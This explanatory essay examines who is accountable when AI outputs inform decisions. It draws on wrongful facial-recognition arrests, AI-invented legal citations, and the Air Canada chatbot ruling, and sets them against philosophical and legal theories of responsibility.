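# Who Is Accountable for AI-Supported Decisions: The System, the Operator or the Institution

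## What accountability for an AI-supported decision means

An AI-supported decision is one that a person or institution makes by relying on an AI system's score, match, ranking or recommendation. Police officers make such decisions when they act on a face match, doctors when they act on a diagnostic score, and welfare offices when they stop a payment because software has marked a claim as suspicious. If the decision harms someone, several parties might have to answer for it: the person who made it, the institution whose authority that person used, the company that supplied the software and, in some writers' view, the software itself. Accountability is, roughly, a duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of government disagree about who owes that duty when a machine contributed to the decision.

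### The arrest of Jason Killinger

On September 17, 2023, the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police to report a trespasser. Its facial recognition software had matched a man to "M.E.", whom the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping there, according to Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint*, which opened the later lawsuit in July 2025. The man was Jason Killinger, a long-haul UPS driver who had stopped at the casino on a break. He was carrying a driver's licence in his own name, and it was a Real ID, which meets federal standards for proof of identity. The responding officer, Richard Jager, phoned a sergeant and then arrested him despite the licence. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody before a fingerprint check confirmed his name, according to *Incident 1311* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms.

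Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes Jager's reasoning from his body camera recording. He told Killinger that the software had returned a "100% match". He said a reasonable person would look at the match, the pictures and the licence photograph and conclude that one man held two identity documents in two names. He also acknowledged that Killinger might have a double.

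The photographs could not show whether M.E. and Killinger were one man or two men who resemble each other, because they would look alike in either case. Software that searches for resemblance will find just such pairs of lookalikes. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, meaning that the evidence is about as probable under either hypothesis and should hardly change anyone's view of which is true. Only another kind of evidence could settle the question, such as the name on the licence, or the pay stub and vehicle registration that Killinger says he tried to show. Jager explained the licence away by suggesting that someone at Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles had helped Killinger get a false one.

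The 100% figure is a similarity score, not the probability that the match is correct. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists stored for known faces. The probability that a flagged visitor is the banned person also depends on other things, above all how few of the people passing the cameras are banned. Suppose 10,000 visitors pass in a day and two are banned. Software that catches both, but also flags one in every thousand innocent visitors, will produce about twelve alerts, and about ten of them will be wrong however high their scores.

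The false positive rate of the Peppermill's own alerts is in dispute. The casino's security director testified that it was around 10 percent. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* recounts a sworn declaration in which a former guard put it closer to 50 percent. The guard also described up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 percent, some for people who looked nothing like the person on file.

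In his pre-trial questioning under oath (a deposition), Jager acknowledged that he had received no training in facial recognition, and he apologised to Killinger, according to This Is Reno (2026). He also testified about the department's custom of arresting people on such matches, a subject covered in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Monique Sheahan, a Reno detective who reviewed the case afterwards, watched footage of the man the casino had actually barred and saw that he was not Killinger. She testified that she was then under orders not to write a report concluding that the arrest was wrong.

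The remaining claims are so far only allegations. Killinger alleges that Jager used excessive force and fabricated evidence, in part by reporting that Killinger had given the casino's guards conflicting identification. He alleges that city prosecutors charged him with trespass as "John Doe" after the jail had already established his name, and that they later dropped the charge in a way that let them refile it. He also alleges that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests in the same way. His side puts the number at nearly 1,000 people a year, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). The city's lawyers reply that Jager acted properly. They say he could not determine who Killinger was, so he followed protocol and arrested him to get his fingerprints.

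The casino has settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum. In March 2026 Miranda Du, the federal judge in the remaining lawsuit, ruled that Jager has qualified immunity for the arrest itself. This American doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established in law. Claims against him of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence continue. Du also allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant, and his lawyers have since asked her for partial summary judgment, which would establish the city's liability without a jury trial on that point. The motion was pending in mid-October 2026, and no report of a decision had appeared by early December.

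### Supporting a decision and automating it

The system is the casino's facial recognition software. The company that built or sold it has not been publicly named, and the AI Incident Database lists the developer only as "Facial recognition system developers". An operator is a person who receives the output and acts on it. Reno had at least two, since casino guards stopped Killinger because of the alert and Jager then acted on what the casino told him. The two institutions were the Peppermill, which ran the software, and the Reno Police Department, a part of the city, which provided the power to jail someone. If the former guard is right, casino staff knew how often the alerts misfired and joked about it among themselves, but Jager, who needed to know, worked for the police department.

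The arrest was, at least formally, a supported decision, in which a person receives the system's output, has the authority to depart from it, and decides. In an automated decision, the output brings about the consequence without anyone deciding the individual case, as when a payment system blocks a card. Under American law, arrest is a supported decision because an officer needs probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable officer to believe that this person has committed an offence. Under a policy template for police from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, face search results are advisory, are not positive identification and do not establish probable cause without further investigation. The police chief of neighbouring Sparks promised to use his department's new system in the same way, as "supporting evidence and not standalone proof", according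 to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*.

It is harder to say whether the Reno arrest was a supported decision in substance. When Jager told Killinger, "Our hands are tied," he may have meant by the match, or by the protocol for people whose identity an officer cannot settle. One test is to ask what other evidence would have changed the result, given the same output. A government licence did not change it, and nothing did until the fingerprints came back, which suggests that the arrest was close to automatic once the alert had gone out. Yet Jager did deliberate. He compared photographs, considered the possibility of a double, and rang a superior. On that reading, he exercised judgment but did so badly. If he merely carried out the match, accountability would lie more with those who set up the practice, whereas if he weighed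 the evidence wrongly, it would lie more with him. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, makes the two readings hard to separate, because an officer affected by it may sincerely believe that he is weighing the evidence.

The decision to arrest Killinger may also have been wrong for a reason unrelated to the mistaken match. A policing expert retained by Killinger's lawyers contends that the arrest would have violated Nevada law even if Killinger had been the barred man. An account of an AI-supported decision has to cover both whether the output was accurate and whether the decision based on it was sound.

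### Bovens's definition

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what he or she did and justify it to the forum, which is entitled to question the actor and judge the answers, and consequences may follow for the actor. Bovens wanted a concept that researchers could check for, narrower than the praise people often intend when they call an organisation "accountable" because it seems open, fair or responsive. Each part of his definition is a condition, so a police force that publishes error rates is transparent, but on this definition it becomes accountable only when somebody is entitled to question it about them and to judge the reply.

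The actor can be a person or an organisation. Killinger's federal suit began with one actor, Jager, and has had two since March 2026, neither of them the supplier. The software produced the match, but it cannot owe anyone an explanation in any ordinary sense, and people dispute whether that excludes it from accountability altogether.

A forum is whoever may demand the account. The most obvious one here is the federal court, which became a forum for Jager's conduct only because Killinger sued, almost two years after the arrest. Legislatures can also be forums or create them. The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting* reports that Nevada has no comprehensive law on facial recognition and that a 2025 bill that would have made police departments adopt policies on it never received a vote. Bovens also counts informal forums, and the local press has tried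 to act as one, but the city declined to answer Our Town Reno's questions about the case. This Is Reno reports that the City Attorney's Office alleged in federal court filings that the outlet's editor was conspiring with Killinger's lawyer. The outlet calls the allegation false, though it is an interested party.

Bovens's definition requires both an explanation of conduct and a justification for it, which are different things. "The software returned a 100% match" explains why Jager thought he had the right man, but it justifies the arrest only if such a match is sufficient grounds for one. The city's lawyers have tried to show that it is by calling the software "so reliable" in their filings, which is hard to reconcile with the security director's 10 percent and even harder with the guard's 50. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, and the Innocence Project, which works on wrongful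 convictions, have filed a brief supporting Killinger. They argue that a similarity score measures only apparent sameness, and that the corroboration an arrest needs "was wholly absent here". Biometric Update, a trade publication, disputes some of the brief's technical claims but accepts that a match cannot stand alone as evidence. The city also argues that the purpose of the arrest was to establish identity, which may justify it, but the city would have to explain why the licence had not done so.

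Detective Sheahan made an early judgment when she looked at the evidence and concluded that her colleague had been wrong. A forum inside an institution exists to make such judgments. Because of the order not to write a report, there was no document of her conclusion that anyone could act on until it surfaced in the lawsuit. Judge Du's ruling on immunity is a more limited judgment than it may appear, because it settles only whether Jager can be made to pay for the arrest. A court can grant immunity without finding that the officer was right.

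Bovens requires only that the actor *may* face consequences, so a forum that hears a good explanation and imposes nothing has still held someone to account. The casino has paid, and Jager has apologised and could still owe damages on the remaining claims. Reno police received training on facial recognition in September 2025, two years after the arrest, though in a former chief's view such training was not essential. Such consequences need not follow from a finding of fault. A settlement, in particular, ends the questioning and its amount stays secret, so it provides relatively little accountability even though it is a consequence.

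### Causing a harm, answering for it, being to blame and being liable

Much of the disagreement over cases like this one comes from treating four different relations as one. One of these is causation. In the simplest sense, a party causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without what that party did or produced. By that test the arrest has many causes. The casino would not have called without the match, Killinger would have driven on without Jager's decision, and the casino's earlier choice to ban M.E. also counts as a cause. Causation therefore cannot show how to divide accountability, because too many parties qualify, and software qualifies as readily as people.

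A person is answerable when others can legitimately demand their reasons, whether or not those reasons were good. An officer who makes a lawful and sensible arrest still owes the arrested person an explanation, and can give a complete one. So someone can accept that Jager must answer for the arrest without yet blaming him for it.

A person is blameworthy only for a fault that has neither a justification nor an excuse. A justified act was right in the circumstances. An excused act was wrong, but the person should not be blamed for it, for instance because he could not have been expected to know better. Jager's lack of training might excuse him, and if it does, the next question is whether whoever left him untrained is responsible. But Killinger's lawyers contend that even the general public understands that looking like an offender does not make anyone guilty. If they are right, an officer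 hardly needed training to know it, and the excuse is weaker. When every party has a good excuse, some philosophers say there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions. Others deny that such gaps exist.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. It can exist without blame, and someone who is plainly to blame may not be liable, as when an officer has immunity. Cities have no such immunity under American law, but since the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, they have been liable for a constitutional violation only if their own policy or custom caused it. This is why both sides in Reno emphasize training and how many other people the police arrested in the same way.

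In Reno, the software's false match could be a cause of the arrest, and Jager could be the person who must give reasons for it. The commanders who left him untrained could be to blame, and the city could be the one that has to pay.

If one of the four relations can hold without the others, as in that case, someone has to decide how to divide accountability among the operator, the institution, the supplier and perhaps the system, and on what grounds. Some hold that a decision is accountable so long as contrary evidence can change it. After about 11 hours, Killinger's fingerprints did change the decision to hold him. The licence in his pocket had not changed the decision to arrest him, and if his allegations are true, the trespass charge continued after his identity was proved. Is it enough that contrary evidence can change a decision? And must it also be able to change the practice that produced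 the decision?

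## The view that the person who decides should answer

The most familiar view is that the operator is accountable for an AI-supported decision, because a face match or a diagnostic score harms nobody until someone acts on it.

The case for holding operators accountable rests more on their ability to check an output against other sources than on their having the last word. A detective can phone a suspect's employer to ask whether he was at work that day, while face-matching software can only compare images. If accountability is partly meant to improve decisions, it makes sense to demand it of someone who can discover that an output is wrong before it hurts anyone. Having the last word is also part of the case, but it proves little alone. A bailiff has the last chance not to carry out an eviction, and few people would say that this makes the eviction his decision.

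The philosophers Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argue for this view in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses software to rank job applicants, and April, a Black woman whom the software ranks last because of her race and sex. If the software alone rejects her, April may have nobody she can fittingly blame. Baum and colleagues want a person like Herbert to make the decision, partly because someone who expects blame has an incentive to be careful. They also appeal to justice. Unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April was harmed by something people set up and used, so it seems that one of them ought to be able to admit the wrong and make amends.

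Baum and colleagues argue that a developer could be to blame for a particular ranking only through some earlier fault, such as careless testing. There may be no such fault, because even a well-tested system can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way. Herbert, by contrast, has April's application in front of him. These are reasons to want someone in Herbert's position to be responsible, but they do not establish that he is, and Baum and colleagues do not think that putting a person in that position is enough.

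### Duties that a tool cannot take over

Some operators already had a duty to check their work before AI tools existed. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, considered two cases in which lawyers had put invented authorities before judges. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's.

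The Supreme Court of Georgia reached a similar result in the case of Hannah Payne, whom a jury had convicted of murder in 2023. The trial judge denied Payne's request for a new trial in an order that borrowed heavily from a brief by the prosecutor Deborah Leslie. The brief cited precedents that do not exist. After the justices asked about nine suspect citations, Leslie acknowledged using AI, according to SAN's *A prosecutor used AI in a legal brief*. The justices did not object to lawyers using AI responsibly. They relied on a court rule that makes counsel directly responsible for checking that filings are accurate, barred Leslie from appearing before them for six months, and told the trial court to reconsider Payne's request.

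The rule makes sense because judges read a signed brief on the assumption that counsel has checked it. If a signature meant only that a tool had produced the text, every judge would have to redo the research. The trial judge in Payne's case evidently did not do so. Even here, the operator did not answer alone, because the justices also admonished the district attorney's office and urged trial judges to review proposed orders more carefully.

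Invented citations are about as favourable an example as the operator view could have, because the lawyer knows how to check whether a case exists, and checking takes little effort and gives a definite answer. A doctor with a cancer risk score usually cannot look up the right answer. She can order another test, examine the patient or ask a colleague, but each of these takes time and may carry its own risk.

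Medical law nonetheless puts the duty on the person who decides. An American doctor is negligent if her care falls below what a reasonably competent doctor would have provided, so she can defend herself by pointing to the software's recommendation only if a competent doctor would have followed it. She could also be negligent for ignoring a good recommendation. Under a Texas statute in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI in diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence and review the records the AI creates, and they must tell patients they are using it. Illinois went further for psychotherapists in August 2025, allowing them to use AI for support tasks only if they keep full responsibility for its outputs.

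### The ruling in Osorio's suit

Police officers do not belong to a profession in quite this sense, but American constitutional law gives them a comparable duty to have probable cause when they seek an arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge considered whether a detective can leave the assessment of probable cause to software.

The case began on August 30, 2024, when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his driving licence looked false and refused. The bank's cameras recorded his face clearly, and Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, ran a still through facial recognition software, which returned a police booking photo and a Facebook profile in another name. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Spanish-language legal publication Diario Judicial, reports that Kilmer concluded, for reasons that do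 not appear in the record, that the profile belonged to Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the booking photo. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio resembled the man at the bank only in being a Black man with facial hair.

Kilmer then signed a criminal complaint. He wrote that he had found the booking photo with investigative tools and that it matched the video, but he did not mention AI. A court issued a warrant based on the complaint, and in January 2025 officers arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in Florida. He spent about two weeks in custody, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case for good in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

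Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Assessing probable cause was the detective's job, and he could not delegate it.

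The warrant did not protect Kilmer. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest. The exception is when the officer obtained it through statements that he knew were misleading, or made with reckless disregard for whether they were, and there would be no probable cause without them. Apart from the unexplained "tools" and the supposed likeness, Kilmer's complaint described the crime without tying Osorio to it. Meredith also gave weight to the Florence department's policy, which had put Kilmer on notice that a face match is only a lead and cannot establish probable cause without further investigation.

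Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, arguing that no earlier case had held it unconstitutional to rely solely on facial recognition. Meredith answered that existing precedents were enough, because they already barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from obtaining arrests through recklessly false statements. He added that the conduct was so obviously illegal that no precedent was needed. He compared it to a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by, gets a yes, and tells the court that he used investigative tools. He conceded that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but argued that trusting it without question is not very different in principle.

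The comparison understates the software's value as evidence, because a match from a good system, unlike a random answer, raises the probability that two photographs show the same man. But Meredith's complaint was that, on the facts alleged, Kilmer did nothing to find out how much the match was worth and then kept its origin from the court. ID Tech quotes Meredith's view that there was "good reason" to think the court would have refused the warrant had Kilmer fully informed it. This adds a reason to hold the operator accountable, besides his having the last word. He is often the only person who knows how a conclusion was reached, so any later check by a prosecutor or judge depends on his candour.

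The ruling came early in the case. Meredith had to treat Osorio's allegations as true, Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he may still be granted immunity, depending on the evidence, as Diario Judicial notes.

Judging by an earlier Detroit case, a detective may have to do less than one might expect. Police ran video from a petrol station through facial recognition and put a photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up, where the victim of a carjacking picked her out. Officers arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, but she was the wrong woman. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit in August 2025 because Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned an appeal.

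The line-up did not independently corroborate the match, because the victim may well have picked Woodruff out for the same resemblance that the software had found. Detroit police have since stopped making arrests based on line-ups that come from a facial recognition search. On Levy's reading, an officer can owe nothing after taking the extra step in a way that could hardly have exposed the error.

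### One match in two police departments

Angela Lipps's lawsuit allows a comparison that the other cases do not. In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. According to Lipps's complaint, as summarised in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, a West Fargo investigator ran the photograph on one of the fake cards through Clearview AI's facial recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

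According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, Lipps alleges that West Fargo police saw the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant. Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting a neighbour's children.

She spent nearly six months in custody, first in Tennessee, where she was also held for part of the time on unrelated probation violations, and then in North Dakota. According to a timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), her lawyer told the Fargo police on December 12 about evidence that cleared her. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The charges were dropped on December 23, and she left jail the next day. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

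If her account of West Fargo is right, it is strong evidence for operator accountability. Both departments had the same output, but the consequences differed because of what someone chose to do with it, so the match alone cannot explain the arrest. The contrast also makes it harder for a detective to claim that nobody in his position could have known how little a match proves, since officers in the next town, working on the same thefts, apparently did know.

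The difference may come from the departments as well as the detectives, however. Lipps says that West Fargo had a policy against relying exclusively on a match, and Fargo had no written policy at all. The two sets of officers also had different information. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said in March 2026 that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched with surveillance photographs as well as the picture on the fake card, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. Heck could have learned which picture was used by asking. A fake card need not carry a picture of the person using it, so even a perfectly accurate match would have shown only whose face was on the card, not who had used it.

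Heck and the city deny nearly all of this in their answer to the lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They deny that he presented Lipps as positively identified or that he did no further investigation. They say investigators used the match alongside other methods, and that other agencies ran the searches. They concede that Fargo gave no in-house training on facial recognition. They plead good faith and immunity, and contend that any fault "belongs to Lipps or to other parties the city doesn't control". As of early December 2026, they were asking the court to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

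Zibolski had already offered another defence. Heck's evidence went to the State's Attorney's office and a judge issued the warrant, so there were, in the chief's words, "a number of checks and balances". This defence implies that the detective did not make the final decision. But the prosecutor and the judge could consider only the information they received, and Meredith's reasoning about Kilmer depended on the same point. Lipps says that Heck misrepresented the match to them, which Heck denies. If Heck described it accurately, much of the responsibility moves to the people who approved the warrant anyway.

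### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that people blame operators too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Operators take the blame because they are nearest to the accident, although they may have had little control over it.

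Two of her cases show how this happens. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but operators believed it had closed because of a panel light. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little chance to practise because of automation. All 228 people on board died. People made mistakes in each case, so "human error" is accurate, but it conveniently draws attention away from those who designed the panel or decided how much pilots would fly by hand.

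Elish's objection is about control, so its force depends on how much control an operator had. If Osorio's allegations are true, it hardly excuses Kilmer. Unlike a pilot in an emergency, he had months before the arrest to phone Nebraska, and nothing about the software required him to leave its use out of his complaint. Heck is a harder case, because he had time to investigate but no training or written policy, and he was wrong about which picture the search had used. The objection applies best to Jager, the Reno officer. He was a rookie and his sergeant told him to make the arrest, yet according to Killinger's complaint, as reported by Biometric Update, he took full responsibility for it under oath.

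Disclaimers and policies can also create a crumple zone. A supplier can state that its matches are only leads, and a police department can adopt a rule that a match never establishes probable cause. Both are correct and take little effort to write. Once they exist, anyone who relies on a match for probable cause has broken a rule, even if the department did nothing to make the rule workable. The Florence policy counted against Kilmer in this way. That seems fair if Florence detectives had the time and training to follow it, and less fair if the department expected them to make arrests on matches and kept the policy to protect itself when something went wrong. Reporting on the case so far does not establish which was true.

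### Whose judgment the decision expresses

The philosopher Jannik Zeiser argues in *Owning Decisions* (2024) that attributability can be missing even when the operator has plenty of time and full authority to refuse. In philosophy, an action is attributable to a person when it expresses what that person values or judges to be right. Decisions contain value judgments, and Zeiser claims that when a decision comes from a decision-support tool, it becomes difficult to find a person whose judgments they are.

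The designers of a system that advises doctors on which patients need a biopsy have to set a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but leads to more needless biopsies, so the choice depends on how many needless biopsies one early diagnosis is worth. A doctor who follows the system's recommendation acts on an answer to that question, perhaps without having considered it, and the designers may not have considered it for that patient either. Zeiser holds that the problem can arise even when a tool only supplies information, because someone's choices about what to measure and report already shape the decision.

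This differs from Elish's worry, and an operator can avoid one and still face the other. It also does not excuse operators. Osorio alleges that Kilmer exercised no independent judgment about whether Osorio was the man at the bank, and that is why Kilmer may be liable. He could be to blame for handing over the judgment even if the conclusion was not really his.

Institutions often try to settle who is responsible for AI-assisted work by making a rule. The Arizona Department of Public Safety lets its troopers draft reports with AI, provided that the trooper remains the author, checks the draft against body camera footage and answers for its accuracy. Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, report that Judge Daniel Fenzel reviewed an arrest report with a note that AI had helped to generate it. He could not tell whether the trooper or the software had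 written the factual allegations, so he could not find probable cause. He released the suspect, though the case could continue. A rule can make the trooper answerable for every sentence without showing a judge which sentences report what the trooper saw.

One might reply that people often adopt judgments from elsewhere. We still regard a doctor's decisions as her own when she follows a clinical guideline that someone else wrote. Ye (2026) makes roughly this argument in *When No One Owns the Judgment* about scholars who use AI to review papers. On Ye's account, a reviewer can make an AI-generated criticism her own if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. If she cannot, Ye calls the judgment "unowned", even when her name is on the review. This seems right, but it narrows Zeiser's problem without removing it, because the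 operator must be able to make the judgment her own, and many systems give her nothing to assess except a number.

### Systems that give reasons

Baum and colleagues propose to remedy that situation with explanations. They start from a condition that most philosophers accept, that people are blameworthy only for what they knew or should have known. Suppose Herbert thinks April is the best applicant, but the software ranks her last. It may have detected a weakness he overlooked, or it may be repeating an old prejudice. He cannot tell which from the ranking alone, so he is partly guessing whichever way he decides. If April then suffers an injustice, his ignorance may excuse him. Having a human decide is therefore not enough to close the responsibility gap. Herbert also needs an explanation, and Baum and colleagues favour one that gives *reasons*, meaning considerations that count for or against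 the recommendation.

If the software reports that April lacks a required qualification, Herbert can check her file and consider whether the requirement is sensible. If it reports that she took two years away from work, he can decide that this should not count against her. He can then agree or disagree, and explain himself to April afterwards, which a list of numerical weights would not equip him to do in the same way.

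This goes a long way toward answering Zeiser. Herbert can now weigh the considerations himself, and his decision can express what he thinks matters in a manager. One difficulty is that a system can give a plausible reason that played no part in its output, and this matters even if Herbert verifies the reason and finds it sufficient. Suppose the software cites the missing qualification when the applicant is a Black woman but ignores the same gap in others. Every reason Herbert checks will be true, and he will sincerely endorse each rejection. The discrimination will remain, because it lies in the pattern across applicants and he sees them one at a time.

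Explanations are also of limited use in face matching, because the system's only reason for a match is that two faces look alike, which a detective can judge for himself. Kilmer had both pictures, so no explanation from the software would have helped if, as Osorio alleges, he did not examine them properly. Fargo's detectives might have gained more, though less from a reason for the match than from being told which image the search had used.

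The proposal is a much weaker answer to Elish. Reasons improve an operator's understanding, but the operators she describes lack control. A caseworker with four minutes per file gets no more time when the screen displays an explanation, and a junior officer whose sergeant has told him to make the arrest is no freer to refuse. Reasons might even make the crumple zone worse. After a harm, the institution could use a log to prove that the operator saw the grounds for the recommendation and approved it, which would make him look more culpable than if he had seen only a score.

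Baum and colleagues see an advantage in having a human decision-maker, who is easy to identify as a candidate for blame when many people have contributed to a harm. Elish's cases give reason to doubt that advantage, because the person who is easiest to find may be the one who could do least. Baum and colleagues accept that companies may also bear responsibility where they could and should have done more. An explanation makes an operator fairly blameworthy only if he also has the time to test it and the authority to act on what he finds, and his employer usually controls both.

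## The view that the institution should answer

One reason to hold the institution accountable for an AI-supported decision is that it largely determines how well its staff can check the system's output. An employer decides, for example, how long a caseworker may spend on each file and whether she needs permission to depart from a score. The institution also supplies the authority to act. Richard Jager could jail Jason Killinger only because the city of Reno had given him the power to arrest people. The institution also chose the system. If the software lets fewer people handle more cases, the institution keeps the savings, and it seems fair that whoever gains from the speed should pay for the resulting mistakes. An institution can usually afford to do so, whereas a detective or a nurse usually cannot.

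The best reason for holding the institution accountable is that it can change the procedure. An operator who finds out that a score is unreliable can decide her own next case differently, but she normally cannot change the threshold, warn every colleague who uses the same software, or reopen last year's cases. This matters more with flawed software than with a careless employee, because the software can make the same mistake in every office that uses it, not only in one person's files.

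These reasons support different conclusions. An insurer's wealth is a reason to make it pay, but not evidence that it did anything wrong. The insurer is answerable for using its authority because the people affected can fairly ask why it used that authority against them. Blaming the insurer requires proof of a fault, such as setting a target that penalized staff for disagreeing with the software.

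### Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties

Under the long-standing doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even without proof that the employer itself did anything wrong. If a hospital's nurse negligently gives the wrong dose, the patient can sue the hospital even if it trained and supervised her perfectly. In a 2012 judgment about abuse at a Catholic residential school, the UK Supreme Court gave several reasons for the doctrine, including that employers are more likely than employees to have money or insurance and that they create the risk by having employees do their work. Both reasons also apply when a nurse acts on an AI system's score.

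But to hold the hospital liable as an employer, the patient has to show that an employee committed a wrong. If the nurse did what a reasonable nurse would have done with the information on her screen, she committed none. A system that is hard to question may therefore protect the hospital as well as the nurse, since it makes her reliance look reasonable. The patient would then have to prove that the hospital itself was negligent, for instance because it bought the system without testing it, and the hospital holds the evidence for that in its files.

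Non-delegable duties solve part of this problem. Someone who hires a competent independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's negligence. If the duty is non-delegable, however, they can hand over the work but remain liable if the contractor does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council owed such a duty to a ten-year-old girl who had suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Under the conditions Lord Sumption set out, the claimant must be especially vulnerable or dependent, as a pupil or a patient is, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant performs its duty. The defendant must have delegated a function that is part of that duty, and the contractor must have performed it negligently.

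A patient whose hospital lets software read her scan easily meets most of these conditions. The difficult one is the contractor's negligence, because software cannot be negligent in law. A court would have to find that the supplier was careless, or treat the software as the hospital's own instrument, so that its output counts as something the hospital said or did. A Canadian tribunal has taken roughly the second approach.

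### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. Its reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary price, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

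Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called a remarkable submission. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had carelessly given false information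 on which Moffatt reasonably relied, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Vicarious liability would have been hard to apply because no employee had typed the wrong answer. Rivers avoided the problem by treating the statement as the airline's own. He based his decision on the airline's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, so he did not make it liable for every error. The ruling does not bind any court, and it gives little guidance to an institution that tests its software thoroughly and still gets a wrong output, because Rivers said little about what reasonable care would have involved.

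This case was easy in one respect, because the chatbot dealt with the customer without any airline employee involved. When a physician or an officer is involved, the institution can argue that the output was only advice and that a qualified person made the decision. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, is making that argument in court.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people over 65, and Medicare Advantage is a version of it that private insurers run with public money. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, including time in nursing facilities, for the company's Medicare Advantage plans. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million, according to Ross and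 Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT. It estimates the patient's length of stay and discharge date. It also estimates how much function she may regain and how much help she will need afterwards, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

Such an estimate describes what happened to other people. If half of the similar patients had gone home by day 17, the estimate cannot show which half a given patient belongs to. Medicare coverage depends on whether the patient needs skilled care every day, and someone can find that out only by looking at her condition.

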